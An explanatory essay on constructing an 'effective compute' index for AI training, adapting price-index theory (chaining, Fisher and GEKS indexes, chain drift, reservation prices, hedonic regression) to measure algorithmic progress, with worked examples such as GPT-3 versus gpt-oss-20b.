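# Building an Index of Effective Compute That Corrects for Algorithmic Progress

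## What effective compute means and why an index is wanted

Effective compute measures how much computation a developer used to train an AI model, corrected for how good the training methods were. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) through a very long series of arithmetic operations, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Each use of the finished model, called inference, takes further computation.

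Researchers like to measure training compute because they can count it, and because more of it tends to produce a better model if the methods stay the same. But engineers keep finding better designs, cleaner data and better ways to refine a model after its main training run, so the same number of FLOPs produces a better model in 2025 than in 2020. Statistical offices have long had a similar problem with money, since a thousand dollars buys a different computer every year, and an index of effective compute would use their methods.

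### The same budget, five years apart

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with about 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens (fragments of words). OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives its training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition as it reads forward. Working backwards to calculate how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and multiplying this by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives approximately the paper's figure.

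In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives no FLOP figure, but it reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and gpt-oss-20b took "almost 10x fewer". If each chip managed about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 40% of its usual peak, about 210,000 chip-hours would come to roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of two. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, treats the two models as equal in training compute in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

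They are far from equal in ability. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark now known as MMLU. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models, and the questions in MMLU are multiple-choice and cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Random guessing scores 25%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%.

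| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | 4.8 × 10^21 | 25.9% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 24.9% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 26.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | 3.3 × 10^22, plus fine-tuning | 48.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | about 3 × 10^23 | 80.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | about 3 × 10^23 | 85.3% |

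Part of the change is in how OpenAI allocated the compute. Only 3.6 billion of gpt-oss-20b's 20.9 billion parameters are active for any given token, and compute estimates usually count only the active ones, as *UberWeb* (2026) does for open models. On that count, 3 × 10^23 FLOP is enough to train on about 14 trillion tokens. The newer model has about a forty-eighth of GPT-3's active parameters and may have been trained on more than forty times as much text.

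The comparison favors the newer model. GPT-3 answered by picking the most likely letter, whereas gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning first, which uses extra computation. This makes little difference on MMLU, but on a 2025 mathematics competition, moving from low to high reasoning effort raises the model's score from 37.1% to 91.7% with no additional training compute. MMLU's questions have also been public since 2020, and some may be in later training data, but only extensive leakage would explain a gap of about 40 points.

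### From scaling curves to effective compute

A scaling curve is the relation between training compute and performance for one fixed set of methods. The four GPT-3 rows form a crude one, which stays flat at the level of guessing up to 13 billion parameters, then rises 18 points for nearly 14 times the compute. Comparing two sets of methods means drawing a curve for each and finding how much training compute each needs to reach the same level of performance. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the older methods' compute to the newer methods' at that level. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) credits the concept to Davidson and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023.

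Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated base set of methods. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10^25 FLOP with methods that give a 3-fold gain over those of the base year. The model's effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount that would have been needed to reach the same performance with base-year methods.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from an older method A to a newer method A′ as a function f(C) such that A′ with C/f(C) FLOP matches A with C FLOP. If the two methods' curves of performance against compute are parallel (with compute on a logarithmic axis), f is constant and a single multiplier is enough. If the newer curve is steeper, the gain might be 3 at 10^23 FLOP and 10 at 10^25, so anyone who quotes a single figure has to name the scale at which it holds. This scale dependence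 causes trouble for every method of building an index.

The table shows two further difficulties. First, the horizontal distance between curves means little where a curve is flat. From 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, GPT-3's compute rises almost fivefold but its score does not change, so this test would not detect a fivefold gain in that range. Second, nobody trained a GPT-3-style model large enough to score 85%, so the compute the older method would need has to be extrapolated. Ho extrapolates from the non-reasoning GPT models and estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Compounded over the five and a quarter years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, that gives a total gain of anywhere from about 40 to more than 4,000 times. The effective compute of gpt-oss-20b, measured in GPT-3's FLOP, therefore lies somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27.

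The other difficulty is the UnifiedQA row. UnifiedQA is T5-11B, an earlier language model that took about a tenth of GPT-3's training compute, with further training on question-answering data. It beat GPT-3. The comparison is not quite fair because UnifiedQA was more specialized, but "the methods of 2020" evidently include recipes that differ about tenfold in efficiency on this one test, so choosing a base period is not enough to determine a base method.

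### A price index counted in FLOP

If a laptop still costs $1,000 but runs twice as fast as last year's, a price statistician records a price drop, because last year's quality now costs less. Effective compute applies the same reasoning to AI models, but uses the FLOP needed to reach a given quality instead of the price in dollars.

OpenAI's 2020 post *AI and Efficiency* likened compute in different years to dollars that need an inflation adjustment. OpenAI measured the training compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and found that by 2019 a newer design, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less. Economists divide spending by a price index to get a real quantity. Effective compute is similarly a model's training FLOP divided by an index of the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of performance, with the base year set to 1. In the paper behind the post, *Measuring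 the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown used effective compute to put hardware, spending and algorithms into a single graph.

The parallel with price indexes is especially weak when older methods have never reached the new level of performance. A statistician can look up what shops charged for a laptop, but nobody has ever reached today's best performance with 2012 methods, and it may be impossible with any amount of compute. OpenAI's post acknowledged that the first appearance of a capability may reflect breakthroughs that reduced the resources needed from infeasible to merely high, which measuring efficiency at a fixed level doesn't capture. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay revised in 2026, sets aside a group of changes as not really quantifiable as efficiency, including training on human feedback and handling images as well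 as text. If no amount of older-style training would reach the new level, the compute-equivalent gain is infinite, and an index has to leave that level out or cap the gain by some rule.

### Training cost, running cost and capability

People often confuse the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance, the compute or money needed to run a model at that level, and the performance itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls one model more efficient than another if it needs less training *or* inference compute for the same performance. That is a reasonable plain-language definition, but anyone building an index has to choose between the two, because developers can use more of one to reduce the other.

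gpt-oss-20b shows how far the two can part. Per token it needs about a forty-eighth of GPT-3's computation. On competition mathematics at high effort, however, it writes more than 20,000 tokens per problem, which cost as much as some 400 tokens from GPT-3. A small model that reads an enormous amount of text in training is cheap to run for its ability, and a developer with millions of users may happily waste training compute to get one. An index of training efficiency will mark that model down for a sensible business decision.

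Capability can also rise while training compute falls. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI achieved this by focusing on post-training, the refinement that follows the main run on text. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on tasks such as coding and search, so a chart of raw FLOP would show a decline. These figures cover only the final training run; with experiments included, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop. Capability scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index avoid the need to count compute by scoring models on benchmarks alone, but a difference in scores can't be converted to FLOP without estimating a scaling curve.

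### Frontier progress and catch-up

Suppose a laboratory reaches a new level of ability with a huge training run, and a year later a smaller developer reaches it with a twentieth of the compute. This is catch-up, a fall in the compute needed for something a model can already do. Frontier progress is how much more capable the best models are than they would have been if developers had used the same large compute budget with older methods. Catch-up is visible in released models, but measuring frontier progress requires a comparison with a giant training run that used outdated methods, and nobody has done one.

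Estimates of algorithmic progress can differ enormously depending on whether they measure it at the frontier or below it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes the advance of the best models mainly to compute, which grew by a factor of close to 5,000 over the period studied, while algorithmic improvements shared across developers contributed a factor of 7.5. Below the frontier, the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. That figure is the extreme case and includes techniques particular to one developer or one model, so its ratio to 7.5 isn't a clean measurement. Still, figures from the same paper could be used to make algorithmic progress look slow or fast.

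Catch-up can be quick because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the output of the model they are chasing, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute, according to Ho, though such comparisons usually leave out the teacher's own compute. Ho also notes that distillation moves the scaling curve to the left without giving access to higher capabilities for the same compute, so followers can catch up quickly even when the frontier does not advance. Replication costs in dollars also depend on hardware prices. The forum essay's example, a program called nanochat, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 at one 600th of the training cost, partly because hardware has become cheaper.

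*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but acknowledges that the concept doesn't distinguish frontier progress from catch-up, or gains at small scale from gains at large scale. It defends the abstraction as useful enough and notes that major laboratories plan with it. That seems fair for a model meant to explore scenarios, but an official statistic would need more justification.

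### What the index is for, and what it must pass

Forecasters want a single growth rate for the inputs to AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment and better algorithms to get growth in effective compute of about 10 times a year. Economic statisticians want to separate changes in AI spending into changes in price and changes in quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates that price indices miss 86% of the fall in price at constant quality if they follow only models on sale in both periods. Regulators and safety teams want a trigger that keeps marking the same level of danger as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold set in training FLOP must be lowered once developers can build dangerous models with less compute.

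These users need different numbers, so a defensible index first needs a stated target. The forecaster needs a measure of frontier progress, the regulator needs one of catch-up as well, and the statistician mostly cares about the cost of running models. A series labelled "algorithmic progress" has no definite meaning unless it specifies the level of performance, the scale, the base methods and the treatment of teacher models.

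The index should also be insensitive to arbitrary choices, such as Hernandez and Brown's use of AlexNet's accuracy as their fixed performance level. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) argues that such a low level tends to understate progress compared with a higher one. If a different level gives a materially different rate of progress, the maker of the index should publish both rates or explain why one of them suits the purpose.

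Accounting for known errors is harder than attaching an interval to an estimate. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as a residual, the growth in capability that growth in training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital can't explain. The residual also includes every error made elsewhere in the estimate, such as a wrong guess at a secret training budget, leaked test questions, or unaccounted-for reasoning at answer time. The same paper argues that the standard model is misspecified because algorithmic progress so far has helped more at large scales, and an interval computed from a misspecified model can be narrow and still exclude the true value.

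The last test is whether the index predicts what its users need to know. A forecaster can fit the index on models released up to some date and check whether it predicts the scores of later models better than raw FLOP and release date do. For a safety trigger, the index should predict how models rank on dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model can give serious help with harm) more accurately than raw FLOP does. If it can't, a regulator would do better to keep using raw FLOP and test the models directly.

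## What index theory says about chaining and the base period

Price statisticians have long dealt with a problem like that of non-parallel scaling curves. If bread gets more expensive while televisions get cheaper, a single figure for the change in prices depends on how much weight each product gets. In an index of effective compute, levels of performance correspond to products, and the training compute needed to reach each level corresponds to its price. A new method may reduce the compute needed for some levels more than for others.

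With two or more products, no pair of formulas can calculate a price level from each year's prices alone and a quantity level from its quantities alone so that the two always multiply to total spending. Wolfgang Eichhorn proved this in 1978, as Diewert and Shimizu (2025) recall in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*. Index theorists therefore compare periods in pairs and look for a price index and a quantity index whose product equals the ratio of total spending in the two periods. Effective compute is the quantity here, so choosing a formula for the price index also determines how fast effective compute grows.

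### The formulas and the tests

Let p0 and q0 be a product's price and quantity in the base period, p1 and q1 its price and quantity in the current period, and s0 and s1 its shares of total spending in those two periods. Σ and ∏ run over all N products.

| Index | Formula | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Σ p1q0 / Σ p0q0 | What the old basket costs now, relative to what it cost then |
| Paasche | Σ p1q1 / Σ p0q1 | What the new basket costs now, relative to what it would have cost then |
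| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | The two baskets have an equal claim, so take the geometric mean |
| Törnqvist | exp[Σ ½(s0 + s1) ln(p1/p0)] | Average the proportional price changes, weighting each product by its mean share of spending |
| Jevons | [∏ (p1/p0)]^(1/N) | Average the proportional price changes with equal weights, which requires no quantities |
| Divisia | exp[∫ Σ s(t) d ln p(t)] | Let the weights change continuously as time passes |

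The Laspeyres and Paasche indexes are equally plausible but usually give different results. The Fisher and Törnqvist indexes are compromises between the two periods. The Divisia index is a theoretical limit that statisticians can't calculate exactly because they observe prices only at intervals. *Divisia price and quantity indices* (Balk, 2005) treats it as a line integral, a sum of tiny changes along the path that prices and quantities took. Its value can depend on the path as well as on the end points. The classical justification for chaining, which multiplies many short comparisons together, is that the result approximates the Divisia index.

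The time-reversal test requires the index from 2020 to 2025 to be the reciprocal of the index from 2025 to 2020. Laspeyres and Paasche fail it, while Fisher, Törnqvist and Jevons pass. In 1896, the Dutch economist Nicolaas Pierson proposed giving up index numbers altogether because so many common formulas failed the test.

Circularity is harder to satisfy. It requires the comparison of 2020 with 2025 to equal the comparison of 2020 with 2023 times that of 2023 with 2025, so that a chain and a direct comparison always agree. Laspeyres, Paasche, Fisher and Törnqvist all fail this test. Jevons passes, and so does the index that Joseph Lowe proposed in 1823, which prices one fixed basket in every period. Fisher (1922), in *The making of index numbers*, held that only formulas with constant weights pass perfectly. He also thought constant weights were wrong in theory, because comparing 1913 with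 1914 calls for different weights from comparing 1913 with 1915. Four years later, Konüs and Byushgens proved a version of his claim. If a circular index must also equal 1 when prices don't change, and must not depend on the units of measurement, it has to be a geometric average with constant weights. Lowe's index is an exception if the quantities in its basket change units along with the prices. An index whose weights are updated over time therefore generally can't guarantee that its chained and direct comparisons will agree.

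*Exact and superlative index numbers* (Diewert, 1976) gives economists' main argument for the Fisher and Törnqvist formulas. Diewert called a formula superlative if it gives the exact change in the cost of living for buyers whose tastes follow a flexible equation, meaning one that can closely approximate any other smooth equation of its kind around a given point. Both formulas qualify, and they nearly agree when prices and quantities change little. But the argument assumes that buyers minimise the cost of a given standard of living, and that assumption carries over poorly to training compute. A household buys many products at once, while a leading laboratory may put most of a training budget into one large model. Without a basket of purchases to supply the weights, the maker of a compute index has to choose them.

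Another defence of the Fisher formula does carry over, which is that it passes 21 reasonable tests, including time reversal, and no other two-period formula passes them all. The *Consumer Price Index Manual* (IMF et al., 2025) covers both arguments.

### Three methods and two levels

One of the 21 tests requires the index to lie between the smallest and largest individual price changes. If scaling curves are parallel, all the individual changes are equal, so every formula that passes this test gives the same gain, whatever the weights. The formula and weights matter when improvements are scale-dependent, which is common among past improvements according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

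Suppose three methods, A (the oldest), B, and C (the newest), need the following amounts of compute, in arbitrary units, to reach a low level and a high level.

| Method | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1,200 |
| B | 4 | 300 |
| C | 2 | 100 |

The direct gain from A to C is 4 at the low level and 12 at the high level, and both figures are correct. Suppose one researcher compared A with B when only the low level mattered, and another later compared B with C at the high level. Chaining their results gives 2 × 3 = 6. If they had used the levels in the opposite order, the chain would have given 4 × 2 = 8. A gain of 6 may well be correct at some level in between, but the calculation doesn't show which.

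The chained gain, (8/4) × (300/100), is wrong because B's two figures, 4 and 300, don't cancel. They would if both links used the same level, since (8/4) × (4/2) = 8/2. A geometric mean over a fixed set of levels also chains consistently. The mean gain is √(2 × 4) = 2.83 from A to B and √(2 × 3) = 2.45 from B to C, and their product, 6.9, equals the direct gain from A to C, √(4 × 12). In logarithms, each gain is the difference between two methods' average log compute over the two levels, so B's average is added once, subtracted once, and cancels.

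This is the Jevons formula. The others need weights, so suppose that developers always spend half their compute on runs at each level. That means 150 low-level runs for every high-level run with method A, 75 with B and 50 with C. Expressed as gains, the reciprocals of the price indexes, the results are:

| Formula | A to C directly | Chained through B |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Paasche | 8.0 | 7.5 |
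| Fisher, Törnqvist or Jevons | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Fixed basket of one run at each level | 11.8 | 11.8 |

The direct Laspeyres and Paasche figures match the two mixed chains by coincidence. Chaining narrows the gap between Laspeyres and Paasche because each link uses more recent weights. This is a standard argument for chaining, and it holds here because compute needs fall steadily. The last row shows why simply adding up FLOP is misleading, because the high-level run uses so much more compute than the low-level one that the result is almost equal to the high-level gain alone.

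The geometric mean is consistent only if its levels and weights stay the same for the whole series, and levels go out of date. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU was a reasonable standard in 2020, but the compute needed to reach it today is of little interest. Replacing it halfway through the series produces a mixed chain like the one that gave 6, unless someone measures the older methods at the new level. Equal weights also make a level that hardly anyone uses count as much as one that matters to everybody.

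### One year's progress at two scales

The compute level at which the algorithmic gain is measured matters even over a single year. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model on 10^25 FLOP, then a better one in 2026 on 3 × 10^25 FLOP with improved algorithms. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the gain at the 2026 scale is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3. The company could also measure the gain at the 2025 scale by training a model with the 2026 algorithms on 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5.

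The first calculation is a Paasche comparison, because it takes the current model's performance as the basket and finds how much compute that performance would have needed a year earlier. A Laspeyres comparison would start from the 2025 model's performance and find how little compute the 2026 algorithms need to match it. Davidson's second calculation holds compute fixed instead of performance, so it fits neither type and measures the gain at a performance level between those of the two models. If the gain rises as a constant power of the compute that the older algorithms need, his two figures imply a Laspeyres gain of about 2.1. The measured gain from one year of research is therefore 2.1, 2.5 or 3.3, depending on the comparison. If every year were the same, five years at 2.5 would multiply to about 98, and five years at 3.3 to about 410.

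Which figure to use depends on what happens to compute. Davidson wants to know whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could set off runaway progress while the stock of chips stays nearly constant. Many models of this process depend on a parameter r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, and predict runaway progress if r is high enough. If compute won't grow, counting gains that depend on more compute inflates r, so 2.5 is the better input. The right figure for describing growth between 2025 and 2026 is 3.3, because multiplying it by the threefold growth in physical compute gives the tenfold growth in effective compute. Using 2.5 would leave a quarter of that total unexplained.

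Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice, since he thinks companies probably measure their progress every few months and compute grows little in between. In index terms, measuring this often produces a chain of short links. Shorter links bring the results of the two calculations closer together, but the chain leaves out something that a direct comparison includes.

In another of his invented examples, mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model is active for each token, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. If developers adopt it at the smaller scale and then scale up, the chain records the factor of 1.1 at adoption and no further gain, because both sides of every later link use mixture of experts. A direct comparison at 10^25 FLOP gives 4. Each link is correct, but the chain misses a factor of 3.6, which is the benefit of running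 an old idea at a new scale. Epoch AI suspects that a handful of such ideas account for much of the measured progress.

MIT FutureTech notes in the summary of its research, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that progress can appear exponential relative to one baseline algorithm and be zero relative to another. For example, suppose algorithm B's advantage over algorithm A doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If developers use B throughout, increase compute tenfold each year, and invent nothing new, their algorithms improve twofold each year measured against A but not at all measured against B.

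### Chain drift and its remedies

Chained indexes of retail prices drift for different reasons. Diewert (2021), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, gives an example with two products over four periods. The first always costs 1 and sells 100 units. The second normally costs 1 and sells 10 units, but in period 2 it goes on sale at half price and shoppers buy 5,000. In period 3 the price is back to 1, but shoppers have stocked up and buy only 1 unit. In period 4 they buy 10 again.

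All prices and quantities have returned to where they started, so the index should be back at 1. The chained Laspeyres index ends at 1.872, because it weights the price cut by 10 units and the price rise by 5,000. The chained Paasche index ends at 0.512. Even the chained Fisher and Törnqvist indexes end 2 to 3% too low. Such large swings in sales do occur in practice, as when sales of a Dutch detergent rose about a thousandfold when its price halved.

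The 2004 edition of the international manual recommended chained superlative indexes. One reason was that 2 or 3% of price quotes disappear each month in many economies. At that rate, only 16 to 30% of the original products remain after five years, so a fixed base no longer represents the market. Diewert now writes that the advice "does not always work out too well", because it assumed smooth trends.

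The compute that a published recipe needs to reach a given level doesn't bounce in this way. Training efficiency has no sales or seasons, and nobody can stockpile it. The remaining sources of drift are measurement error and changes in the levels or weights from one link to the next. If both links use the same measurement of the method they share, an error in it cancels, just as B's number did. If each research team measures that method with its own training runs and its own version of the benchmark, the errors accumulate. Independent errors of a typical factor of 1.2 per link would grow to a factor of about 1.8 after ten links.

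The usual remedy for drift is a multilateral index, which compares many periods at once. GEKS, named after Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc, uses each period in turn as the base, calculates a Fisher index from it to every other period, and takes the geometric mean of the results. The resulting index satisfies circularity within the set of periods. With three methods, GEKS gives the direct comparison two-thirds of the weight and the chain one-third. Suppose the links in the example gave 2 and 3, for a chain of 6, and a third researcher compared A with C directly. At the high level, the direct comparison would give 12, which GEKS combines with 6 to get 9.5. At the low level, it would give 4, which GEKS combines with 6 to get 4.6. Both sets of results are internally consistent, but GEKS does not help decide which level matters.

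Each new period also changes the averages and therefore the figures for earlier periods, which statistical offices are typically not allowed to revise. Some offices therefore calculate multilateral indexes over a rolling window. When a new period arrives, they drop the oldest one, recalculate, and splice the new window onto the published series. They can splice at the earliest period the two windows share, the latest, or one in between. Diewert considers the average of all possible splices the safest choice, but he and Shimizu call the question of which splice is best unsettled. None of these methods removes drift completely. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025) compared the leading methods on eight years of data for 178 product categories and note that none is universally accepted.

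Splicing is less necessary for a compute index, because researchers can accept revisions and a new experiment with an old method should change the old figures. A rolling window would make sense mainly where a law or contract refers to the index and depends on past values staying fixed.

### Levels that older methods cannot reach

All of these calculations need a value in every cell of the table. A cell would be empty if nobody had trained method A to the high level. The run might cost too much, or A's scaling curve might flatten out below that level, so that no amount of compute would be enough.

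In the first case, a statistician can estimate the missing number. The time-product-dummy method, a simple relative of hedonic regression, treats the logarithm of the compute needed as the sum of one number for each method and one for each level. Fitted to the other five cells, it estimates A's high-level compute at about 490 instead of 1,200, and the overall gain from A to C at 4.4 instead of 6.9. The regression assumes parallel curves, but these methods' curves are not parallel. A curve fitted to A's own results at several smaller scales would give a better estimate, though it would still be an extrapolation.

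In the second case the gain is infinite, and it becomes unreliable well before the older method's limit. Imagine an older method whose error rate is 20% at 10^22 FLOP and falls towards 10%. Each tenfold increase in compute halves the remaining distance. The method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach 12.5% and roughly 4 × 10^28 to reach 10.1%, and it can't reach 10% with any finite amount. If a new method reaches 10.1% with 10^24 FLOP, its gain is over 40,000. If it reached 10.5% with the same compute, the gain would be about 200, and a few ambiguous test questions could easily account for the difference in error rate. An index should therefore leave out levels close to the older method's limit as well as those beyond it.

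If A would need infinite compute to reach the high level, the Paasche, Fisher, Törnqvist and Jevons gains are infinite too. A Laspeyres index shows a gain of 4, because nobody reached the high level in the base period and it therefore gets no weight. The mixed chain still gives 6, because it never uses A's figure for the high level. Chains are therefore convenient when methods change quickly, but they can give a finite figure for a comparison that has no finite answer.

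Price statisticians have a similar problem with new goods, such as smartphones, which had no price in 1995. In 1940, John Hicks proposed filling such gaps with a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy the product. The index then includes the fall from that price to the one actually charged. The estimate depends on the equation the statistician assumes for buyers' tastes. The popular CES equation, which assumes that any two products are equally easy to substitute for each other, implies an infinite reservation price for every missing product. The price index still remains finite, because buyers could make do with other products.

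Diewert and Shimizu still regard the infinite prices as a weakness. They describe a more flexible equation, which they used in a study with two colleagues. It put reservation prices on average about 32% above the predicted prices of products on sale. The CES approach also leaves the size of the gain from a new product uncertain. Two ways of estimating the elasticity of substitution (how readily buyers switch between products) gave 23 and 5 for rice in Japan. On the standard CES calculation, a new variety that took 20% of spending would lower the price index by about 1% with the first estimate and 5% with the second.

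Reservation prices apply better to the use of AI than to its training, because they depend on what buyers could do instead. A firm without access to a model that writes reliable code can hire programmers, or run a weaker model many times and check the results, so the better model is worth a finite amount to it. The compute-equivalent gain allows no such substitutes, because it requires the old training methods to deliver the same performance. One could let the old model use more inference compute or human help and add the cost. The result would be finite, but it would be a different index, one that measures the cost of getting the work done. For training compute, it seems better to report the gain at levels that both methods can reach and to list the newly reached levels separately.

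### Which base for which question

A fixed base suits a regulator who has put a threshold of, say, 10^25 FLOP into law and wants to know how much compute today's methods need to match what that amount achieved in the base year. The regulator needs a direct Laspeyres comparison at the capability level that base-year methods reached with 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has to extrapolate the old methods, provided that someone trained a model of that size at the time. But the comparison ignores capabilities that appeared later, and the tests that defined the level eventually become too easy to be informative. Lowe suggested renewing his basket every five years, which is probably too slow for AI benchmarks. Outdated weights also cause substitution bias, but Diewert estimates this at only 0.15 to 0.40 percentage points a year in consumer prices, far less than the disagreements over level in the examples above.

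A moving base compares each year's methods with the previous year's and leaves the results as separate annual rates. It is the natural choice for judging how productive a year of research was. Missing overlap is rarely a problem, because last year's recipe is still available and its scaling curve needs little extrapolation. The company has to state whether it measured the gain at the new model's scale or at last year's budget. Publishing both would require one extra training run at the smaller scale, and Davidson urges AI companies to release such data.

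Chaining suits long series in which the first and last methods have no useful level in common. A chain multiplies the gains from successive rounds of research, each measured at the scale in use at the time, which may be what an economist studying the returns to research effort wants. It is a poor measure of how much 2012-style compute today's best model is worth, because it misses what old ideas gained from later growth in scale. The links should be short, and each should use at least two levels that both neighbouring methods can reach, so that readers can see how much the choice of level matters. Direct comparisons should be published alongside the chain where they are still possible, so for the three methods in the example, the 4 and the 12 should appear with the 6.9.

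## How hedonic methods carry over from prices to compute

Index formulas compare a product's price at two dates, but quality improvements often come in products that weren't on sale at the earlier date. Suppose a company charges $2 per million tokens for an AI model all year, and in June it releases a much better model at the same price. A matched-model index misses this improvement because it follows only products on sale in both periods. It records no change, since the old model's price stayed the same and the new model has no earlier price.

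Products that disappear also distort a matched-model index. Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, points out that newer products have usually made them obsolete, so their market value was falling. A matched-model index drops them and averages the price changes of the survivors, so it misses that final fall in value. About 85% of the personal computers in the sample disappeared each year. Between 1995 and 1999, Pakes's hedonic index fell by 15 to 19% a year, while the matched-model indexes hardly moved.

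A matched index can also overstate how fast prices fall. *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (Bajari, Cen and colleagues, 2021) covers clothes that Amazon sold between 2013 and 2017. Its matched index fell by 3.1% a year and its hedonic index by only 1%. Chain drift may explain part of the gap. Shops also tend to mark clothes down before withdrawing them, and a matched index records the markdown but not the full price of next season's version.

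A matched-model index would be useless for training compute. The compute used to train a finished model never changes, so the index would stay at 1 and fail to measure algorithmic progress, which appears only in new models.

### The record on computers

A hedonic index uses a regression, an equation fitted to data, to estimate how price depends on measured quality. The price change that quality doesn't explain is the change at constant quality. Andrew Court introduced the method in 1939 and Zvi Griliches revived it in 1961, both for cars. Griliches related list prices to features such as horsepower, weight and length. In 1967 Gregory Chow applied the method to mainframe computers, relating their rents to memory size and the time needed to fetch data from memory and to perform a multiplication. He found that rents at constant quality had fallen by about 20% a year in the early 1960s.

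Until the end of 1985, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, assumed that computer prices never changed. It then adopted a quality-adjusted index developed with IBM, and this raised measured growth in the real output of computers. In the IBM research, hedonic indexes for processors fell roughly twice as fast as a matched-model index between 1972 and 1984.

A matched-model index can work well for years and then stop working, as David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel showed for microprocessors in 2018. Intel used to cut the price of an existing chip when a better one came out, so the old chip's price reflected the new chip's quality. It largely stopped doing this in the mid-2000s. From about 2009 to 2013, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's preferred hedonic index fell by more than 40% a year, while the official producer price index fell by less than 10%. *The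 Price of Intelligence* finds that AI companies price their models much as the later Intel did, barely changing the posted prices of existing models when better ones arrive.

### Two ways to hold quality constant

The simplest hedonic index comes from a time-dummy regression:

ln p = a + β × quality + month effect + error

Here β is the rise in log price for one more unit of quality, and the month effect is a number shared by all products on sale in that month. The change in the month effect is the log price change at constant quality. Suppose four different products sell at these prices:

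| Month | Quality | Price |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | $1 |
| January | 2 | $2 |
| December | 2 | $1 |
| December | 3 | $2 |

In each month, one more unit of quality doubles the price, so β is ln 2, or about 0.69. The average price is the same in both months but average quality rises by one unit, so the month effect falls by 0.69, which means the price at constant quality halves. In general, the change in the month effect equals the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average quality. A matched-model index can't be calculated here because no product is on sale in both months.

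Hedonic imputation fits a separate regression for each period and uses both to price the same product. If h1 and h2 are the fitted price functions and x1 is a product sold in the first period, the price change is h2(x1) − h1(x1), even if the product has disappeared by the second period. This lets β, the coefficient on quality, change between periods. Suppose log price is 1.0 times quality in January and 0.6 times quality in December. The price then falls by 33% at a quality of 1 and by 70% at a quality of 3. Pricing January's products gives a Laspeyres-type index, and pricing December's gives a Paasche-type index. A time-dummy regression gives a single number between the two, which doesn't show that the fall depends on quality.

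Imputation needs enough products in each period to fit a curve, and a market with few sellers may not have them. A common compromise is to rerun the time-dummy regression over a moving window. *The Price of Intelligence* uses 13-month windows because β for AI models roughly halved during the period it covers.

### What the regression lets one infer

Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, showed that β generally depends on both buyers' tastes and sellers' costs, so it can't be read as a measure of either one. Buyers with different tastes and sellers with different costs meet at different points along a price curve. The slope of the curve at a given product equals the value of a little more quality to the people who chose that product, but it doesn't measure what they would pay for a lot more. The curve need not be straight, because buyers can't combine or split products at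 will. In Rosen's example, a buyer can't combine two six-foot cars into a twelve-foot one.

Pakes treats the fitted price as the expected cost of production plus the expected markup. A new product usually lowers the markups of its closest rivals, so the regression coefficients should change whenever one enters the market, and they may even have the opposite sign from the one expected. He doesn't regard this as a reason to reject the regression, since the price index needs only the fitted prices.

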